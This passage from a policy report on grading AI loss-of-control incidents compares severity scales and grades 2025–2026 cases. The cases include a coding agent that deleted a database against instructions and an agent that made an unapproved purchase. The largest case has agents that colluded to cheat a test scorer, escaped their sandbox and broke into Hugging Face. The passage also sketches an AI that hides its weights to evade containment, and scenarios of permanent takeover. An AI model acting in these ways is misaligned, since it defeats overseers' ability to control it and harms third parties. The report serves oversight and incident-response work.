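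Grading by cost also requires deciding what counts as a single event. Suppose that 300 companies use the same coding agent, and a faulty update makes it delete a database at each of them in the same week, at a cost of $5 million per company. Counted separately, the deletions are all Deviations, but together they cost $1.5 billion and pass the threshold. It seems right to count them as one event when one fault caused them all and one fix would end them, because anyone responding would treat them that way. Without such a rule, a developer could keep a national-level event out of the middle grade by reporting it as many smaller events.

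### Two readings of the middle grade

Readers of the scale disagree about whether a Bounded event is hard to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the grade as "high severity and low persistence", while Bollinger and colleagues describe it as severe damage that is "difficult but not impossible to contain". The trading system would fit the first description perfectly but the second only partly.

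The original text supports Bollinger and colleagues. In their list of the three grades, Stix and colleagues define this one as "difficult, but possible, to contain". Another version leaves out the difficulty, describing events that are "ultimately possible to contain, albeit at a plausibly high cost", but the next sentence describes the AI system as challenging to contain. Their examples are also hard to contain. In one, people can stop the AI system only by shutting down or replacing critical servers, and in another, CyberChain Reaction, removing the AI takes a long time.

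The other reading probably comes from comparing Bounded with Strict. Anything that people eventually stop has low persistence compared with harm that lasts forever, but "low" then covers both a system that takes a second to switch off and one that takes years to remove. An official who has learned the grade from this summary will expect the off switch to work, and may plan for a few hours of disruption when the event will last for months.

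### Whether Strict must mean extinction

All four Strict scenarios on the graph end in human extinction, but the definition is wider. It covers events that are "maximally severe and permanent", and Stix and colleagues give extinction as an example. They place the border at existential catastrophe, which they explain as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, and this could happen while people are still alive.

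In another invented case, AI systems run the farms, power stations, courts and police. Everyone is fed and most people are comfortable. But no vote, strike or act of sabotage changes what the systems do, and nobody will ever find a way to change it. Researchers call this permanent human disempowerment.

Stix and colleagues did not decide whether this outcome is Strict. They left it out of their scenarios because it was too uncertain to quantify, and they list how to quantify it, where it doesn't imply extinction, as a question for further research. Difficulty quantifying an outcome doesn't show which grade it belongs to, especially when the grade in question is the only one that doesn't depend on such an estimate.

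There is a good case for grading a comfortable life under AI rule as Strict. The loss of control is permanent by definition and affects everyone. It is also a purer loss of control than extinction, which ends human control by killing everyone. If the systems start to cut food supplies in the second century of their rule, nobody can correct them, so a comfortable first century is little evidence of how severe the event will turn out to be.

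The first argument against the highest grade is that an event's severity depends on how badly people fare as well as how many it affects. A long and comfortable life without political power is a loss, but it's hard to call it maximal harm when the same grade includes everyone's death. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says in a note that scenarios where regaining control is impossible will not always lead to extinction or even catastrophe. They range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and people can't get out of any of them.

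Disempowerment is also vaguer than extinction. Most people today have almost no say over interest rates or foreign policy, so a grader would need to decide how much more influence they must lose to count as disempowered. People might also recover from disempowerment, however poor their prospects look, whereas extinction is permanent. Limiting Strict to extinction would avoid disputes about which outcomes qualify.

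On balance, permanent disempowerment belongs in Strict, because people can't limit what happens next. The objection about severity is the most serious, but it rests on treating the harm as already complete. If Strict were kept for extinction alone, a grader would also have to call the comfortable world Bounded, which means that people can contain the event, and by description they can't. The vagueness is a reason to set a high bar. Humanity as a whole must have lost every means of changing the course of events, not just some of its influence. A grader should still write "disempowerment" or "extinction" beside the grade, because most people would care a great deal about the difference.

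*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that disruption alone can be enough for loss of control, even if no AI is in charge. An AI system could wreck the institutions and infrastructure through which people act together, then stop working when the power failed, leaving the survivors with no ruler to overthrow. If they could never rebuild, the event would be as permanent as the comfortable dictatorship. The test should therefore be whether people can recover their say, whoever or whatever holds power in the meantime.

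### Knowing that containment is impossible

A Strict event is one that people can never contain, but nobody can observe that an event will never be contained. During an event, officials know only which methods have failed and which they haven't tried.

Some definitions let officials judge during an event whether control has been lost, but not whether the loss is Bounded or Strict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control with the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which an official can check by asking whether anyone has a plan with a reasonable chance of working. The answer doesn't separate the two grades, because people can regain control even after a point when nobody has a clear path, as they do in CyberChain Reaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers recovery that is "either extremely costly or impossible",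 so officials can apply its definition without knowing which of the two is true.

Whether an AI system is impossible to contain also depends on the defences people have prepared. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends measures such as physical controls that let humans rapidly shut down energy infrastructure, and argues that they can turn an "impossible" recovery into an "extremely costly" one. The same AI system could therefore cause a Strict event without these measures but a Bounded event with them.

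Officials can also make the opposite mistake and believe they have contained a system when they haven't. The same paper describes an AI that hides its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in pieces across many people's devices. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that governments are lifting their emergency measures, the program restarts the AI, which now has information about how the first attempt failed. Until then, everyone would have graded the event as Bounded and considered it finished.

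Either judgement can be wrong, but wrongly declaring a live event Strict is the more dangerous mistake, because officials might give up while they could still win. The grade should therefore be Bounded as long as anyone can act against the system, with the note "no known way to contain it" so that nobody takes the grade as reassurance. According to the paper, impossible scenarios need no response plan because no response would succeed. That is reasonable for planners deciding beforehand where to spend money, but officials should not apply it during a live event.

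This makes Strict mainly a grade for scenarios, whose writers can stipulate that nobody ever recovers. Officials facing a real event can responsibly report, at most, how likely they think the event is to become Strict.

### Whether a Deviation is a loss of control

Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" only for Bounded and Strict events, partly because the EU Code of Practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a single deleted database is too small to be a systemic risk.

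The Code's wording weakens this argument, because the Code covers "risks from" people losing the ability to direct a model. It requires the risks to have a significant impact, but sets no minimum for the damage that the loss of ability itself must do. A single deletion would then be too small to be a systemic risk and still be an example of what creates one. The Code also requires that a systemic risk can spread at scale. This condition is easier to meet when applied to the model instead of the incident, because a widely used model that ignores a clear instruction at one company probably has the same weakness wherever it runs.

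The main argument on the other side is that small failures and large ones can involve the same inability to direct a system. A user tells a coding agent to change nothing, and it deletes a database. An engineer tells an AI that runs a continent's power grid to end a blackout, and it extends the blackout. Neither person could make the system follow an instruction. The damage differs because one system had access to a company's data and the other to a continent's electricity, and how much access a system has depends on where people deployed it.

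Several definitions fit this view because they contain no minimum level of harm:

- Uuk and colleagues adopt a definition from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, on which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.
- The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, uses a definition that Bollinger and colleagues quote. An AI system must depart from its authorised constraints so far that the operator is "no longer able to prevent or constrain undesired and unintended outcomes", or can't return it to a safe state.
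- Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) defines loss of control simply as the situation where people have stopped controlling an AI system and its effects.

These definitions differ in how they treat small events. IST's definition clearly covers the hypothetical agent on rented servers, regardless of the $5 million in damage. It less clearly covers the database deletion, because the user could still stop the agent from doing anything more. Apollo Research has proposed a damage threshold, but its one-line description of loss of control at the start of a short web page doesn't include one. The omission hardly amounts to a change of position, but it does show how naturally people define the term without a threshold.

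Another reason to include small events is the view that losing control is itself a psychological harm, which Barrett and colleagues say needs to be prevented "regardless of other consequences". That seems too strong for most Deviations, though someone who has watched an agent destroy months of work might disagree.

Even sympathetic readers have not kept to the exclusion of Deviation. Uuk and colleagues list it as one of three degrees of loss of control, and Bollinger and colleagues make it the lowest band on a severity scale for loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues also write that a chatbot which gets round a guardrail is "technically a loss of control event", but that it is not the same problem as a superintelligent agent resisting shutdown and does not need the same response, so they distinguish the two by grade rather than by name.

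A separate argument for using the term sparingly concerns blame. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) objects to AI companies presenting security failures as models getting out of control. Before OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment, people had designed the environment, lowered the safety limits for the test and given the agents a tool that let them reach the internet. Someone could have reviewed and prevented each of those decisions. On this view, talk of uncontrollable models draws attention to the technology and away from the company's choices.

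People can lose control of a system through their own mistakes. A driver who never has the brakes checked is to blame for the crash and has still lost control of the car. The commentary is right that the phrase "loss of control" can serve as an excuse, but an incident report can name the people who made the decisions and also record that the system did something they could not prevent.

Ignoring small events also has a drawback. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about its report on monitoring loss of control, presents the framework as a way to track "warning shots" and tell policymakers about them before it is too late. Early warnings are likely to be small. If developers only have to report a "loss of control", and the term excludes every event below $1.4 billion, most of those warnings will never reach anyone outside the company.

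A Deviation should count as a minor loss of control if someone tried to direct, change or stop the system and failed. Not every AI error meets this test. The database deletion does, because the user had given an explicit instruction, and so does the purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, because OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything. An agent that misreads a vague request doesn't meet it, because nobody had clearly told it to do otherwise. Stix and colleagues' worry about false alarms still matters when officials speak to the public, but officials can address it by always giving the grade along with the term, or by calling such events control failures.

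### Grades for the hard cases

The table applies these tests to the cases above. "Invented" marks the examples made up for this section.

| Case | Harm | Can people stop it? | Grade | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes a production database | Small | Yes, easily | Deviation | Yes, minor |
| Agent misreads a vague request | Small | Yes, easily | Deviation | No |
| Same faulty agent at 300 companies (invented) | $1.5 billion in total | Yes, with one fix | Bounded, for severity only | Yes, if it ignored instructions |
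| Agent on scattered rented servers (invented) | $5 million so far | Not at a price worth paying | Bounded, for persistence only | Yes |
| Trading system breaks its limits for an hour (invented) | $5 billion | Yes, at once | Bounded, for severity only | Yes, briefly |
| CyberChain Reaction | About $13.3 trillion | Yes, slowly and at great cost | Bounded, on both counts | Yes |
| Live event with no known way to contain it | Great and still growing | Nobody knows | Bounded for now, with a warning that it could become Strict | Yes |
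| People live comfortably but can never regain a say (invented) | Permanent, for all of humanity | No | Strict, marked "disempowerment" | Yes |
| Human extinction | Maximal | No | Strict, marked "extinction" | Yes |

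## Other scales that could be used instead

The agent on scattered rented servers was hard to grade because the only measured boundary on the Apollo scale is a sum of money, and the agent costs very little. Other scales measure harm by type, the safeguards that failed, people's ability to intervene, the strain on institutions, or how far and how long the effects reach. Most of these scales were not designed for loss of control, and each can describe only part of such an event.

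### Harm already done

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the harm from each incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems. A language model reads the reports and gives the incident one of five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in each of 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. Ten categories come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation.

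MIT FutureTech, a research group, surveyed experts on how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. The levels have numerical criteria for countable harms. The Catastrophic level, which is the highest, starts at more than a million deaths or about $100 billion in losses. A $100 billion loss scores 75 on the Apollo scale, well inside the middle grade. The MIT levels therefore give more detail about moderate events than the Apollo scale does, but the highest level doesn't distinguish an event that kills a few million people from human extinction.

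A clear advantage of rating deaths and financial losses separately is that nobody has to put a price on a life, so an event in which an AI system killed 20,000 people couldn't be rated minor just because it did little other damage.

The disadvantage is that an incident gets 13 ratings and no overall grade. Mylius (2025), who describes the rating tool he built in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, does not claim that the same level is equally bad in every category. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), an analysis of the tracker's data, treats the ratings as ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the sum of the ratings would mean little.

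This causes trouble when an incident does moderate harm of many kinds. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten incidents against criteria for deciding when one needs an international response. In one, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Another involved psychological harm among chatbot users. Both reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. The tracker's category for psychological harm may help with the second case, but a grader still needs a rule for combining categories.

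The ratings are also somewhat unreliable. Mylius's spot checks suggested that for about 20 percent of incidents, the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels, which is a lot on a five-level scale. However, MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

For loss of control, the larger problem is that the tracker rates only harm. Someone who can't switch off an agent that has broken nothing so far has suffered no obvious type of harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm from intangible harm, which nobody can directly observe, and notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. A database of harms will therefore tend to be weakest on events where people lost control of an AI but suffered no other loss.

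An older CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database also displays, covers some of these events because it counts harm that "nearly occurred" as well as harm that did. An agent that almost killed someone can therefore get the same rating as one that did, so a reader can't tell from the rating whether anyone died.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates actual harm from potential harm. *Name it to tame it*, its introduction to the terms, calls an event that causes harm an "AI incident" and one that could cause harm an "AI hazard". The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds more severe versions, including the "serious AI hazard" and the "AI disaster". Separating the two kinds of harm seems better than merging them, because an official can report a small incident and a serious hazard in the same event. But someone still has to judge how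 serious the hazard is, and the nuclear industry has a much more detailed method for that.

### Barriers lost: the nuclear event scale

Most things that go wrong at nuclear plants hurt nobody, because when a pump fails or a worker skips a step in a procedure, another safeguard prevents an accident. In 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought together experts who created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how much such events matter. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains that a scale based only on actual consequences would have put all the harmless failures at the bottom, even though some are much more significant than others.

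| Level | Name | Example or typical event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Nearly all safeguards fail at a site that could have had a major accident |
| 2 | Incident | Safeguards fail badly, or the event has limited consequences |
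| 1 | Anomaly | Safeguards weaken, with no other consequences |
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |

Nuclear Engineering International lists the nuclear accidents at Kyshtym and Tokaimura among its examples. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls events without safety significance "deviations" on its page *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. On Apollo's scale, a Deviation can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the word could mislead anyone who works with both scales.

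Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials check an event against three criteria, and the highest result becomes its rating:

- *People and the environment* covers radiation doses and the release of radioactive material.
- *Radiological barriers and control* covers failures inside a large facility, even if nothing gets out. Three Mile Island, where the reactor core suffered severe damage, is the standard example.
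- *Defence in depth* covers events in which some safeguards failed and others prevented any harm.

To rate an event for defence in depth at most large sites, officials start with the worst that could have happened if every safeguard had failed. They then count the independent safety layers that remained. An event that leaves a dangerous site with one layer gets a higher rating than an event that leaves it with three. Officials can raise the rating by one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards, if the procedures were inadequate, or if the event revealed a poor safety culture.

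The manual caps the defence-in-depth criterion at Level 3, because the events it covers only made an accident more likely. An event can reach Level 3 only if the activity could have led to an accident of Level 5 or above. An event with no casualties can therefore count as a "serious incident" under this criterion, but not as an accident.

INES also accounts for harm that a quick response prevents. If a town evacuates quickly after a large release of radioactive material, the residents may receive small doses, and a rating based on doses would make the accident look minor. For the accident levels, officials therefore measure how much material escaped. An AI scale that counted only damage would similarly underrate a very serious event in which a company isolated its network minutes before an agent would have wrecked it.

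INES also has weaknesses. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, compared INES levels with the cost of the events and found that Fukushima would need a score of 10.6 to fit the general pattern, but the scale stops at 7. The top level has no upper limit, so it hides large differences between events, much as the wide middle grade does on the Apollo scale. The study also argues that some Level 3 events belong at Level 2.

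### Whether INES could work for AI

Nobody seems to have published a full AI version of INES. The closest proposal is *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which draws on reporting rules from other industries. In 2024, for example, a nuclear utility notified its regulator because a plant's secondary containment had been out of service for eight hours. In the life sciences, the US National Institutes of Health counts any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill. Both rules apply when a barrier fails, which is usually easier to establish than potential harm. But they only determine whether an event counts as an incident, not how serious it is.

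A graded scale for loss of control over AI could copy the three criteria of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The first would measure harm to people and property instead of radiation doses. The barrier criterion would cover anything that had got past its limits, such as an agent with passwords it should not have or a copy of a model on an outsider's servers. Defence in depth would cover the safeguards that remained.

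Suppose an agent at a bank gets around its permission check and tries to move customers' money, but a second check blocks the transfer. The loss is zero, so the event is at most a Deviation on the Apollo scale. A grader using the nuclear method might assign Level 2, because the agent could have moved a great deal of money and only one safeguard stopped it. If both checks relied on the same monitoring model, one trick could have defeated both, which would raise the rating to Level 3.

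Such a rating would be harder to defend than a nuclear one. Engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor contains, which limits how bad an accident can be. An AI system's worst case depends on what it can reach and on its capabilities, which experts disagree about. Graders who expect advanced AI to be very dangerous would rate many small failures at the cap, while sceptics would rate them near zero. Independent safeguards are also harder to count, because two AI monitors with similar training may well miss the same things.

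Graders who disagreed about the worst case could still agree on which safeguards had failed. That information would be useful, and a dollar figure doesn't include it.

### Control itself

A scale can also measure how much control people still have. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. A person, a company or humanity as a whole needs four things to be in control:

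- the ability to set goals and change them
- a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls "requisite variety"
- goals that fit together, both across the organisation and between its parts and the whole.

This list helps explain why nobody can remove the agent on rented servers. The hosting firms know what they want and can close any account they find, but they lack capacity because the agent starts another copy elsewhere each time. Their goals may also conflict, because the agent pays its bills and each firm earns money from a customer the industry as a whole wants gone. "Bounded for persistence" records the failure but not these two reasons for it.

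The paper also argues that control is relative to who has it and at what level. The hosting firms have lost control over who uses their servers, but humanity has lost no control over its food supply or its laws. A grader who follows this approach would write a short profile of the event instead of giving it a single grade.

The definition is very broad, though. The paper's examples include courts swamped with fake evidence and an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. The paper accepts that loss of control in this sense has been possible for a long time. It also lets whoever sets the goal decide what "plausible" and "reliable" mean. A hosting firm that stopped trying to remove the agent and aimed only to limit its spam might then seem to be back in control. The paper partly addresses this by listing giving up on a goal as one way to lose control, but a grader would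 still have to decide which goals the firm should have kept.

The AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan, uses two narrower criteria. *Observability* is how far people can monitor an AI system's reasons, internal state and data flows in real time. *Controllability* is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour. The book combines them into four situations:

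| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Ideal: people can find the problem and contain it quickly | Limited control: people can see the problem but can't intervene |
| **Unobservable** | Limited observation: people can intervene but can't find the cause, so they do too much | Unmanaged: people can do neither |

Limited observation is easy to overlook. A hospital that can't tell which of its AI systems is altering records can still stop them, but it may have to switch them all off and work without them. On the Apollo scale, this would show up only as a higher cost.

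The agent on rented servers falls into the worst category. People can see its spam and sometimes find its accounts, but they can't monitor its internal state or contain it. An unmanaged system that ran a country's power grid would be in the same category, so responders can't use the book's four situations to decide which emergency to handle first. The situations are better suited to checking an organisation's readiness, which is what the AI Safety Institute designed them for.

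Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, grades the failure of control more directly. It separates four levels of failure:

1. An AI system makes a wrong recommendation.
2. It takes an unauthorised action.
3. People try to intervene and fail.
4. Nobody can bring the system back under control.

In the article's main example, an operator withdraws a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The interface confirms the order, but another agent that the system delegated work to keeps making changes through a separate service. The intervention has failed, regardless of whether any shipment goes astray or what the system was trying to do.

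The article also requires that people be able to notice the problem, decide what to do, intervene and confirm the result before unacceptable harm occurs. By this test, the operators of the trading system that lost $5 billion in an hour had lost control of the operation. They could switch the system off at once, so it scored low for persistence, but they found out too late to prevent the loss. Both judgements are useful, since the persistence score reflects how easily the system can be switched off and the article's test covers the whole response.

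The article also usefully allows for missing evidence. If nobody can show that an intervention worked, graders should describe control as unverified rather than lost or intact. Graders using any scale could apply that label early in an event.

These levels are weak because they leave out harm, so the cheap agent reaches the same top level as an AI system that has taken over the world.

### Strain on institutions

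Gomez and colleagues note that Nguyen, writing for The Future Society in 2025, distinguishes AI incidents, emergencies and crises and proposes that governments prepare for crises. Emergency planners commonly use such terms to rank events by how much they strain responders. Staff can handle an incident with their normal procedures. An emergency needs urgent action and extra resources. A crisis overwhelms the usual arrangements, so leaders must make major decisions with little information and no suitable plan.

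Measuring strain helps a government see when ministries need help, but strain depends on the responders as much as on the event. A failure of AI systems in hospitals might be an incident in a country with trained staff and paper records, and a crisis in a country without them. The first country could also make an incident look like a crisis by overreacting. The IAEA manual rules out using the size of the emergency response to rate a nuclear event, partly because authorities sometimes take precautions that the release didn't justify.

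The agent on rented servers would be an incident for each hosting firm but probably not an emergency for anyone. Removing it would still need cooperation between many countries, so low strain doesn't mean that national authorities can manage alone. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado (2026) treat loss of developer control as a reason to escalate immediately, before anyone has confirmed any harm. They argue that there is little time to intervene in such cases and that no single organisation can see the whole danger. Under that rule, an agent could warrant an international response even if it strained nobody.

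### Scope and permanence

The Apollo scale's measure of persistence covers stopping the harm but not repairing it. Gomez and colleagues assess permanence in four layers: whether people can contain the event, restore control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. A company that stopped its coding agent but had no backup of the deleted database would have contained the event and restored control, but it could not restore its technical systems. A campaign of manipulation might be reversed at the first three layers and still leave a country where people no longer trust elections. People cannot contain the agent on rented servers, although there would be little to repair if they could.

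In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. The levels of scope, from narrowest to widest, are personal, local, global, many later generations and all later generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and crushing. An existential catastrophe is crushing and affects every later generation.

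Unlike Apollo's graph, this grid has two independent axes, so it can include events that are trivial but last forever. If nobody ever removed the agent on rented servers, its effects would be almost imperceptible to most people but would reach later generations. Bostrom's earlier grid, from 2002, had only personal, local and global scope, so it could not have shown the agent's persistence.

The grid is hard to use during an event because nobody yet knows how many generations the event will affect. It also gives little information about control, since a plague and an AI takeover can fall in the same place on it.

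Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a colour-coded scale in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2018), based on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worried to be about an asteroid that might hit the Earth. Colours are easier to understand than very small or disputed probabilities, and they let policymakers compare different dangers quickly. But the colour describes a future risk, not an event that has happened. If an agent sent spam, the incident would not get a colour. It could only change the colour for AI risk in general, if experts thought it showed that a catastrophe was more likely than they had believed.

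### The same agent on every scale

The table puts the agent on rented servers through each scale. The INES result assumes an AI version like the one sketched above.

| Scale | What it measures | Result for the agent | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Cost and persistence | Bounded, for persistence only | How small the harm is, unless the grader adds it |
| MIT severity scale | Harm of each type | Low for financial loss, Negligible for most other harms | That nobody can remove it |
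| INES, adapted to AI | Harm, failed barriers and remaining safeguards | Level 1 to 3, depending on the worst the agent could do | How uncertain that worst case is |
| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | Whether people can set and achieve goals | Hosting firms have lost control of their servers; humanity has lost almost nothing | The amount of harm |
| AI Safety Institute | Whether people can observe and contain the system | Unmanaged | The amount of harm |
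| Eurasia Review | How far human intervention has failed | Top level: nobody can bring it back | That it only sends spam and wastes computing time |
| Incident, emergency, crisis | Strain on those who respond | Incident | That removing it needs many countries |
| Bostrom's grid | Scope and severity | Almost imperceptible, but possibly lasting for generations | Whether anyone is in control |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | The danger from a future catastrophe | No colour of its own | The event itself |

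The same event can rank at the bottom of one scale and at the top of another without either grade being wrong, because the scales measure different things. An official who hears that an event reached "the top level" should therefore first ask what the scale measures.

### Which scale suits whom

During an event, an operator needs to know whether the last intervention worked and how much time is left. The four levels in Eurasia Review, together with the option of calling control unverified, suit this best. The operator can apply them within minutes, without estimating a cost or imagining the worst case. The AI Safety Institute's two criteria are more useful before an event, when there is still time to improve monitoring.

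A regulator has to learn from many companies' failures, most of which will have done little damage. An INES-style scale would suit this best, because a harmless event could get a high rating if only one safeguard had prevented a disaster. The regulator would also need a severity scale like MIT's for the harm that did occur. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* page warns against using ratings to trigger emergency action or to compare the safety of companies and countries. Both uses would be tempting with AI, but comparing companies by their ratings could easily make one that reports every failed safeguard look more dangerous than one that reports nothing.

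Harm by type and Bostrom's grid work well for a historian, who can wait until the costs are final and people know whether the damage was permanent. The historian should also keep the ratings that officials gave at the time. The IAEA manual recommends a provisional rating when the facts are unclear, then a final one with an explanation of any difference. That difference might be the most important part of the record for an agent that everyone dismissed as a nuisance and nobody ever removed.

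## Grading the real incidents of 2025 and 2026

Real incidents are harder to grade than invented ones because the facts come out slowly, mostly from the organisation whose system was at fault. The procedure below therefore uses the Apollo scale but follows the IAEA's practice of giving a provisional rating and then a final one.

### A procedure for grading an event

1. Write down what people had authorised the system to do. This includes its instructions, the limits on its access, and anything its developer had trained it to ask permission for. It helps to do this first, because in hindsight almost any bad outcome looks forbidden.
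2. Establish what the system did and what it affected. Keep confirmed effects apart from statements that an investigation "found no evidence" of something, which are only as good as the investigation.
3. Estimate the loss as a range, and count deaths separately. If nobody has published a figure, work backwards from $1.4 billion and ask whether the event could plausibly have cost that much.
4. Record three times. *Onset* is the first unauthorised action, *detection* is when someone who could stop the system learned what it was doing, and *containment* is when the system and everything it had started came to a halt.
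5. Ask what it took to stop the event, and whether the operator already had the means.
6. Give the grade, and note which condition decided it.
7. State how confident the grade is and which new fact would change it.
8. Set a date to grade the event again, if possible just after an expected report.

Nobody can do all of these steps for every misbehaving agent. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and study the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The first, second and fourth steps would be enough for the log.

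### Two small cases from 2025

A coding agent from Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools, deleted a production database in violation of an explicit instruction. Stix and colleagues grade the incident as a Deviation. They give no loss figure, but a rough calculation supports the grade with high confidence. A hundred engineers who each cost $1,000 a day would have to spend 38 years on repairs to reach the $1.4 billion threshold.

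When OpenAI's agent Operator made an unapproved purchase, the user's request hadn't forbidden buying anything. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent first, and a grader who looked only at the user's words would miss that limit.

The loss was the price of one order. At $50 an order, reaching the threshold would take 28 million unwanted purchases. This event is also a Deviation, but one fault in a widely used agent can cause many identical purchases. A grader should therefore ask the developer how often the fault occurred before treating a single complaint as the whole event.

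### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI had given its agents permission to break into systems only inside a test, which clearly did not cover attacking another company. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work in sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from the internet and the company's other systems.

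*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

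By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, although the company was still checking whether the intrusion had reached customer data. METR and Redwood did not examine how far the compromise went, so these claims rest mainly on the two companies' own accounts. OpenAI did have outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.

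Neither company's account gives a cost for the incident. A crude low estimate could be 100 people working on it for 25 days at $2,000 a day each, and a high one 500 people for 100 days at $4,000. That gives a range of $5 million to $200 million, which scores 45 to 56, below the border with the next grade at 62. These inputs are guesses and leave out the value of the copied code and data, but the total would have to be seven times the high estimate to change the grade.

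The estimates omit one cost that could be large. According to the Russian magazine Profile, OpenAI later paused the training of powerful models for two weeks and linked the decision to the incident. If the pause cost about $86 million a day, adding it to the high estimate would take the total past $1.4 billion. But OpenAI had already stopped the agents, so the pause was a precaution and wasn't needed to contain them. A grader should note the pause but leave its cost out of the loss, because the size of the response shouldn't affect the grade, as in the IAEA's nuclear ratings.

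The times are harder to settle than the loss. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

- 8 May: an agent in a training run tries to get internet access that it is not supposed to have, and fails.
- 26 May: agents succeed, and an internal team notices some of the activity at around the same time.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline. Testing resumes on 7 July.
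- 8 July: agents reach the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents compromise parts of Hugging Face.
- 19 July: another alert starts the investigation that leads OpenAI to connect its agents to Hugging Face the next day. It begins containment on 20 July.
- 29 July: OpenAI shuts down a last copy of the model family that was mainly responsible.

The event ran for 11 days from 8 July before OpenAI detected it, 72 days after the first failed attempt in May. A grader should give both figures, because the first covers only this event and the second includes the behaviour that led to it. Staff also saw parts of the problem several times without understanding them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. The record should therefore include the date of the first alert as well as the date of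 detection.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents. It blocked the test on 20 July and by 25 July had ended all use of the main model. There is still a case for calling the event Bounded for persistence, because the fixes of early July didn't hold. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material left behind by earlier agents whose runs had ended.

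That argument isn't quite enough. The early fixes failed because OpenAI restarted the tests without knowing how much the agents had been doing. OpenAI's report records no further activity after the company switched off the tests and rebuilt the affected systems, which is normal work after a break-in. The grade is Deviation, with medium confidence. Another recurrence from leftover material would be a reason to raise the grade.

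This case also shows why an early grade needs a review date. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not who operated them or which model they ran on, so nobody could have completed the first step. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July identified the operator, and the reports in late August provided most of the remaining information.

### The UK institute's test runs

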